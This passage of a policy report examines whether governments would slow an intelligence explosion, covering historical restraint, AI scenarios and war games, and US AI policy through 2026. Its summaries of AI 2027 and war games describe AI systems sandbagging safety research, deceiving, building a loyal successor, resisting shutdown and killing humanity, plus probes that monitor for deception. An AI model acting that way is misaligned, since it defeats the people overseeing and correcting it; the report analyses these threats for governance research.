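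| CFCs, 1987: cut production | No | None | Ozone hole | Expected soon | Good, through production and trade records |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17: paused funding | No | Little | Laboratory accidents | Other flu research | Good for federally funded work |

Having a nearby rival did not always lead governments to speed up, since Washington limited nuclear tests and gave up germ weapons at the height of the Cold War. Visible harm helps explain three of the cases of restraint, but not Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons. The best guide to what a government chose is whether it thought it had an adequate substitute. In each case of restraint, the government could still do most of what it wanted by other means. Roosevelt had no alternative to the atomic bomb, and Truman considered his alternative to the hydrogen bomb inadequate, though his scientific advisers disagreed. Verification seems to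 have affected how well restraint worked more than whether governments chose it, because the only convention that nobody could check was also the one that a major signatory secretly broke on a huge scale.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this, and a different selection could change the pattern. After Sputnik, for example, the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it feared a "missile gap". By September 1961, its intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, far fewer than they had predicted.

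On these factors, a warning of an intelligence explosion today would look more like the warnings of 1940 and 1949 than like the others. American officials think China is close behind, the possible military value is large, and the visible harm so far is small. Inspectors could probably find large data centres, but they would have more trouble seeing what researchers were doing inside them. The least certain factor is whether a government would accept a substitute. A limit on further progress would leave existing AI in use, and a government might consider that enough, as the General Advisory Committee considered atomic bombs enough. Truman did not accept that argument once he heard that the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb.

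### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

The table covers decisions that attracted attention at the time. It may miss quieter ones, because a technology that nobody builds leaves little for historians to study. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic alteration of people. Researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised their own moratorium and then agreed on guidelines. Grace gives particular weight to human genetic modification, because it might make a country more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures have avoided it without any explicit agreement. China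 imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Her colleagues looked for cases in which the people who held back did so because of harm to others, and not because they would suffer it themselves. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses roughly this definition. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on three detailed studies by Jeffrey Heninger:

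- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments it would need.
- Nuclear power has spread, but Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

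Rick Korzekwa thinks scientists have the most influence while a technology is new. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke a taboo by publishing on geoengineering in 2006, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Limits on use can also slow development. Nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper in the United States around 1970, partly because companies built fewer of them and learned less.

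Korzekwa acknowledges that AI differs from his cases. It is no longer a new field that a few scientists can discourage, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. His main doubt about the cases is that it is unclear who would have profited. Much of the benefit of geoengineering or safer energy would have gone to the public, so no single company or ministry had a strong incentive to pursue them. AI companies expect to keep far more of the benefit.

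The more serious objection is that none of the technologies in the three studies offered a decisive lead. A country that refused nuclear power paid more for electricity but did not risk conquest. Genetic modification would take a generation or more to have much effect, so a rival would have time to respond. Grace's list includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but she adds that these may not be useful. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists weapons among the cases that its researchers have not investigated. Some countries did refuse nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s although it had the scientists and industry to continue. But a small arsenal would not have given it an advantage over the Soviet Union, and much of Europe already depended on American protection.

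The closest historical test of the objection is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, on condition that inspections and penalties came first. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and refused. The United States kept its lead but did not use it to destroy the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949. A lead that people had called decisive did not stop a determined rival, though the United States had few bombs at the time and a self-improving AI might be a much stronger weapon.

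Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the bomb as a useful comparison for AI partly because scientists in several countries knew in advance how much it might change the world. The comparison is weakest on who is in danger, because an atomic bomb mainly threatened the enemy, while loss of control over AI would also threaten the country that built it. A government that believes the warning therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, a reason that was absent for the technologies in the AI Impacts studies.

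Scientists on the Manhattan Project briefly faced a danger of that kind. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe's calculations soon made this look practically impossible, and the work went on. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have abandoned the bomb if the risk had been more than about three in a million. The physicists could calculate that risk from well-understood laws, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of a takeover within a year is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

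## How scenarios and war games portray the decision

No government has yet had to decide what to do about an intelligence explosion, so researchers have written detailed scenarios of that decision and run war games in which people act it out. In most of them the government speeds up, unless the author or designer set out to show how it could slow down. This is weak evidence of what real officials would do, because the author or designer chose the plot. But the scenarios and games help identify the facts and beliefs that the choice depends on.

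### *AI 2027* up to the vote

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, almost month by month through 2027.

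Early that year China steals OpenBrain's best model. The theft doesn't close the gap, because China has only 10% of the world's AI computing power while American companies have 70%. By August, DeepCent is two months behind. Its AI speeds up research tenfold, and OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold.

In the scenario AI 2027, the White House easily dismisses AI while it only doubles or triples the pace of research, but starts racing once it accepts that an intelligence explosion is under way. It tightens controls on chip exports and wiretaps employees of OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, to catch spies. It plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain if the American lead shrinks. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group prepares for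 an AI that escapes human control. China wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

In the scenarios, governments speed up when they learn of the explosion. Officials consider slowing down only when they also get evidence that the AI is working against its makers.

That evidence arrives in September. Each copy of OpenBrain's new model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies together achieve a year of algorithmic progress every week. The safety team notices that Agent-4 does some safety research better when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes that read its internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. None of this is proof, since the probes raise false alarms. The team wants to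 replace Agent-4 with its weaker predecessor.

In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders demand a pause, as do India, Israel, Russia and China. But the decision belongs to an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees, which the White House has set up. The committee decides by a vote of ten members.

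Those who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. A slowdown would give up the lead unless the United States also sabotaged the Chinese programme, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring. The people deciding would also lose much of their own power if the project slowed.

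### Two endings

In the race ending, one of two in *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the US government deploys the successor throughout the military and the civil service to stay ahead of China. Once there are enough robots to run the economy without people, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon.

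In the slowdown ending, the vote is instead 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

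OpenBrain loses its lead because of this caution. To win it back, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced work at the five next-largest American AI companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. China now wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but they agree on nothing because neither government trusts the other or wants to appear to give in. OpenBrain goes on to build a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which happens to use its power well for the most part.

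This slowdown is very short, and the intelligence explosion continues throughout because Safer-1 still makes research 20 times as fast. The government holds back one model for a few weeks, then takes control of the industry to go faster. Neither ending shows what would happen if a government held back for years.

### What the authors argue and what they stipulate

Kokotajlo and his co-authors support the technical side of the story with separate forecasts of timelines, computing power, security and the goals AI systems might develop. They argue, for instance, that no American AI project is on course to be secure by 2027 against theft by a foreign state. Without the theft in the story, China would be further behind and the committee would have more time.

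Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, as the continuation they found most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the result they wanted, in which people stay in control, and looked for the most likely route to it from the same point. They prefer the decision to slow down but do not recommend everything that follows from it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario described an intelligence explosion "according to our best guess", a description that fits the race ending much better than the slowdown ending.

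AI 2027 also assumes that OpenBrain catches Agent-4, although it calls undetected scheming of this kind "very plausible". If Agent-4 had hidden its aims, there would have been no memo to leak, no public outcry and no vote, and the government would have continued the race it had begun in August. The leak was also lucky, since the company had already removed employees it thought might become whistleblowers.

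The technical forecasts in AI 2027 don't determine the vote. They give probability distributions for when AI will reach each level of ability, but no odds for a 6–4 vote in either direction. If two of the ten members changed sides, the scenario would switch to its other ending.

### How closely events have followed it

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have changed more than once. In July 2025, its authors moved their median forecast for an AI that codes better than the best human engineers to a year and a half later, but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. In December they added that some of their medians had been later than the scenario's date from the start, and that co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030. So the scenario described a fast but plausible case, though many readers took it for a firm prediction.

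By late 2026, the pace predicted in *AI 2027* had held up better than those revisions suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026, and something like the dispute over Fable, the Anthropic model whose use the US government restricted. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not an independent judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*. A more neutral comparison is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. In the scenario, AI can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. But the two figures measure different things, because METR counts improvement from every cause, including extra chips.

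Actual politics have differed from the scenario. In the scenario, companies that have fallen behind ask for rules to slow the leader, but in 2026 the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown, and the president refused. The public learned about misbehaving AI from break-ins, some of which the companies disclosed themselves, and not from a leaked memo as in the scenario. No committee of officials and executives votes on what a laboratory does with its models, as one does in the scenario.

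### Other scenarios

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the government takes over the decision at an earlier stage. He expected AI to be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of national project by 2027 or 2028. He compared Washington's response to AI with the response to COVID-19 in early 2020, when officials ignored the growth of the virus and then, within weeks, Congress was spending trillions of dollars. He imagined the companies joining the project more or less voluntarily and working with the government much as defense contractors work with the Pentagon.

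Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds, because a country two years ahead would have time to pause at the dangerous moment and a country two months ahead would not. Once clearly in front, the United States would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own programmes. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* applies this idea to a very small lead, which OpenBrain uses up in about two months. Aschenbrenner would reply that the United States needs better security and a bigger lead. But racing for a bigger lead encourages China to race harder, and in his account the pause comes only after the United States has won.

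Barnett and Scher's research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out four possible worlds without telling a month-by-month story. In the first, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work and then halt it together. In the second, the United States races to superintelligence through a national project. In the third, governments leave companies mostly alone, as they largely do now, and in the fourth, they rely on deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher think every world except the halt carries too great a risk of catastrophe. They use the four worlds to identify questions researchers need to answer, such as how to verify a halt, and don't forecast which world governments will choose.

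At the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, because the real race no longer resembled one with a single leader. In the sequel, OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. If OpenBrain slowed down voluntarily, another American company would therefore take the lead, even without competition from China, and a government that wanted to slow AI would have to restrain all three companies at once. The sequel also drops the convenient assumption that Agent-4 lets people shut it down. A reader of the version posted on LessWrong noted that the story also depends on the US government acting competently.

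The group's next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, was published in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the thinking is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions and uses the extra years for research on controlling AI. Inspectors monitor chips, with 98.5% of China's in audited sites, according to Astral Codex Ten. Despite the delay, the economy grows far faster than any before it, and the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s.

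The account of how the two governments come to agree is less developed. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes AI dominating the 2028 presidential election, with both candidates trying out increasingly dramatic proposals. Leaders can then race, sabotage rivals, slow down, shut AI down or make a deal, according to the summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

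A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would accept by 2028 the scenario's underlying idea that AI and relations with China are a single problem. He thought a government alarmed enough to make the deal with China would first seize the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. He reasoned that voters dislike these companies, the Defense Production Act is available, and the simplest proposal has an advantage in an election. He also argued that a government could not promise China to control superintelligence while leaving it in private hands. His objection is persuasive about the politics, but a government that had seized the companies could still make the deal, and might find it easier to keep.

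The table sets the scenarios side by side.

| Scenario | What forces the choice | Who decides | What they choose | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Leaked but inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is deceptive | Committee of OpenBrain and officials | Quick fixes, then full speed | Fear of China outweighs uncertain evidence |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same signs | The same committee | A safer model, then a merger of American computing power | Researchers catch the AI, and it does not resist |
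| *Situational Awareness* | Officials grasp that AI will soon automate research | US government | A national project to beat China | A lead long enough to pay for a pause |
| Barnett and Scher, halt | States accept that the danger is extreme | Many states together | A halt | Verification |
| Barnett and Scher, national project | The US government decides to win | US government | A race to superintelligence | Control of the AI, and rivals that do not attack |
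| Barnett and Scher, light regulation | Nothing forces a choice | Companies | Development continues | Catastrophe does not come first |
| Barnett and Scher, sabotage | States see a rival pulling ahead | Rival states | Threats that keep progress slow | Progress that rivals can see and disrupt |
| Sequel to *AI 2027* | A misaligned AI, with two other companies a month behind | Companies and the US government | An attempt to contain an AI that resists | Government competence |
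| *AI 2040* | Fast progress and an election about AI | US and Chinese governments | A verified delay to 2040 | Leaders who accept the danger by about 2028 |

In these scenarios, states hold back for long only when more than one takes part, either by agreement or under threat. No author describes the United States holding back alone for long and keeping control of events. Kokotajlo sees a case for regulating at home before any international agreement, but his group has not written a scenario in which that happens.

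All of them also assume that the warning is right. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and becomes a useful but narrow tool. In it, models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026, which already looks wrong. The possibility of a plateau still matters, because a government that raced would have spent heavily on a lead that never became decisive.

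### Playing the decision out

Unlike a scenario, whose author controls every character, a war game lets other people make the choices. The longest-running game about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which academics began developing in 2019. Players use cards and dice and take the parts of government leaders and company executives (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years.

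Companies generally ended up racing. Their players stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority among themselves. Governments made international agreements, but players broke some of them. Governments that wanted more control sometimes turned to nationalisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deploying a system because of safety. This is the clearest result from any of the games, and it counts against the hope that a warning alone would make people stop.

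The game's design may partly explain why players deploy powerful AI. According to CSER, the Cambridge centre where *Intelligence Rising* originated, the game's purposes are to make radical AI feel more plausible to government and corporate policy teams and students, to teach them about governance, and to study how they think. Only the last is research. Players have a few hours to see what powerful AI does, which gives them an obvious reason to deploy it, and nobody dies if they are wrong. The evidence also rests on what facilitators noticed, so it is better for identifying common patterns than for measuring how often players cooperated.

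The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a player's account of one game, in which AI improved at the scenario's pace and participants made decisions in 30-minute rounds, drawing on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. One person played the AI, which was misaligned in this game.

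The results vary with how the organisers set up the characters. One participant has described two games. In the first, the American president was more worried and more competent than the organisers expect a real one to be, and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, while the other players behaved as expected in real life. The AIs won easily because China had much less leverage over the leading laboratories than the United States did.

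Some games have also included events that no scenario describes. In one, all the AIs were misaligned but chose not to set off an intelligence explosion, because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another, an AI with good intentions openly held back its abilities, and the Western players were horrified because they could not tell what it wanted. Their confusion seems realistic, since an official who saw a powerful system refuse to perform would have no easy way to tell whether it was being cautious or committing sabotage.

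RAND's exercises are closest to the way an American president would receive advice. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials discuss a crisis. In the *Two Moonshots* exercise, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, staff present possible responses, and the group recommends one to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. The players first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

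Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct Chinese progress or speed up American work. Participants often proposed investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a case for giving laboratories access to classified data. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

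This fits race models in which each government's choice depends on how much it values winning and how much danger it sees. Predd and colleagues report that people with national security experience disagreed about both, even when given identical information. The participants also recognised that they had to judge whether the claims, including China's 12-month timetable, were true. In 1942 American officials had to make the same kind of judgement about Germany's bomb programme, and they got it wrong.

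The other published RAND exercises are less informative about the pace of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a different crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. An outbreak of that kind raises the question of who should have access to AI models before the question of how fast laboratories should improve them.

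Together the three reports cover 20 runs, while RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page puts its total at hundreds of simulations. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank hosted a similar exercise, a full day of scenarios. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare immediately for the most difficult cases and calls its findings preliminary.

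### How much weight the games can bear

The simplest limitation is small sample size. Even if all six groups in *Two Moonshots* had chosen to race, that would rule out only a true rate of racing below about 60% at the usual 95% confidence level, and only for people like those RAND invited. The runs also share a script and a design team, so they are less informative than six independent decisions would be.

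A war game's scenario affects the result more than the choice of players does. *Two Moonshots* opens with a Chinese crash programme, so its players are deciding how to respond to a rival. The *AI 2027* exercise includes a player whose AI may be misaligned, which prompts the others to look for betrayal. The same people might race in the first exercise and call for a pause in the second. Real officials would hear about a rival's programme and possible misalignment at the same time, from agencies with different interests, and with no assurance that either report was relevant.

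People who volunteer for a game about AGI have usually thought about AGI already. They know that these scenarios tend to end in disaster, which may make them more cautious than a treasury secretary who has never considered the subject. But they risk nothing by gambling in a game, which may make them less cautious. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Older war games suggest that their results are sometimes informative but that governments may ignore them. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games that American policymakers played during the Cold War, and found in a 2018 article that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. American presidents showed the same reluctance. In September 1964 senior American officials took part in Sigma II, a Pentagon game about Vietnam, in which bombing the North failed to make it give up. The game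 showed the likely consequences of bombing quite well, but it did not change the decision, and the United States began sustained bombing six months later.

Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, writes that their goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and the games are more convincing when designers use them to find out what officials would need to know. The most useful evidence for predicting a government's response comes from comparing players who faced the same crisis, as in *Two Moonshots*, or games that differed in a single character. In the pair of games with a worried American president and a worried Chinese leadership, the American leader's beliefs made the difference between a successful pause and an AI takeover. Two games are very little evidence, but the player's reason, that Washington has more leverage over the leading companies, does not depend on the game.

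## What the United States government has said and done, 2024 to 2026

Most of the leading AI laboratories are American, so the US government could do more than any other to slow or speed up an intelligence explosion. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. They differed over how much the government should know about what companies were building, but neither limited how fast companies could develop AI.

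### From Biden's memorandum to the AI Action Plan

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum instructing defence, intelligence and other agencies on AI. Its full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, pairs American "leadership" in AI with "safety, security, and trustworthiness". Biden told agencies to make it easier to build data centres and power lines, to attract foreign specialists and to protect American companies from spies. He also told the government's AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. The testers had to check, among other things, whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. So by 2024 officials were already concerned about part of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, but they planned only to measure it. In his last week in office,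 Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres.

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report large training runs. Three days later he signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text on CustomsMobile. The new order had no equivalent of Biden's safety tests.

That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. In May the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because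 China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His answer left more room for restraint than his speech, since it made a pause depend on what China did.

Trump published his AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. In a passage that Chiang reproduces, he called it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead abroad, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025). Trump signed three executive orders with it. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one directed agencies to buy only accurate and ideologically neutral language models, another sped up data centre construction,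 and the third promoted exports of American AI.

Some safety work survived the change of president. The Action Plan called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. The Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The contest with the states

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so states have written their own. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments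 they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027, the act will require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours. Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. For example, it bars AI from providing therapy and forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. None of these laws limits how capable AI models may become or how quickly they may improve.

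Technology companies and White House officials still argued that fifty different sets of state AI rules would help China. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Trump in the Oval Office that state laws could cost the country the AI race, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same argument. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reports that Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard" and warned that China could "easily catch" the United States.

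Another attempt to pass a ban through Congress failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order instead. He set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with rules that officials considered onerous. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had correctly objected in advance that an executive order cannot override state legislation, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In 2026 the White House drafted a National Policy Framework for AI, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as a proposal, not law.

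Republicans were far from united behind Trump. Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon called the ban a giveaway to technology companies and said it would stop states from protecting consumers. Neither objection was about the speed of frontier research, although Bannon had separately signed the October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

### A review that companies can refuse

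Trump signed his first order on the safety of frontier models in June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed some of his officials. It was a weaker version of a draft that Sacks had talked him out of signing in May. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), the main change was that developers were invited to submit models up to 30 days before release instead of up to 90, after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases.

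Under Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, whom the government helps choose. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or permits for developing or releasing AI.

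Trump's June order sets up a voluntary review shortly before release, whereas the Biden safety reporting he had abolished 17 months earlier was compulsory and applied to training. PPC Land (2026) nonetheless calls the order a full circle. The order's classified tests cover hacking but, unlike Biden's 2024 memorandum, not the ability to automate AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. The order might delay a release by a month, but the company could train its next model in the meantime.

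Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House presented it as a continuation of existing policy. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) calls Trump "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history".

### From "guardrails" to the Accord

Two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed to already have "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that it was unclear which rules he meant. The claim had some basis, because his administration had used export controls that year to make Anthropic suspend two models.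 The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) links the post to a slogan he has used since 2016, "I alone can fix it". Vance likened the companies' requests for regulation to a "Trojan horse", a suspicion similar to the one he had voiced in Paris.

On 23 September Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) predicts that his speech will guide the administration's next proposals on AI.

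Six days later Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four things, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports:

- Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
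- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- A committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Monitoring during training goes further than the June review, but the companies will do it themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the companies did not agree on a common testing method. The Accord names risks including hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they should not touch, but it does not name the automation of AI research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

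Trump called the Accord morally binding, and it might also come to have some legal weight. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as deception. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump signed that statement two weeks after saying that he was the only guardrail AI needed.

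The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Arnold & Porter finds that the order places no duties on companies and carries no penalties. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it covers ordinary software that makes predictions as well as the most advanced models. This could confuse the debate over restraint, because campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean the systems they want to ban, which nobody has built. Kratsios had 60 days to propose a legal definition for Congress to consider. A new definition, if Congress adopted it, could change which systems existing AI laws cover.

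### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated mission is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

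El Cronista notes that Trump's post gave no deadline and did not explain what authority the Force would have. Nothing the administration had released by then gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. Townhall (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how far the federal government should oversee the technology. Its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. The Force will also review how agencies learn of breaches by AI systems and what they can do about them under existing law.

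Clayton's explanation of the Force's purpose is the administration's clearest argument that moving faster is safer. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries. He added, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks." This is a reasonable argument about dangers from a rival's AI but a poor answer to loss of control, because the country that builds the most powerful AI first is also the first to face that danger. Being first helps with loss of control only if a government uses its lead to slow down, which Clayton did not propose.

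He did suggest that the Force might look at what Congress could do. His example was finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with banks. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because banks' own models badly understated the danger before the 2008 crisis. Financial regulators can also order a bank to stop doing something, but the Force so far has no such power over laboratories.

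### Trump's remarks in November

After Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, Trump told Douthat in an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working with Democrats on them, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

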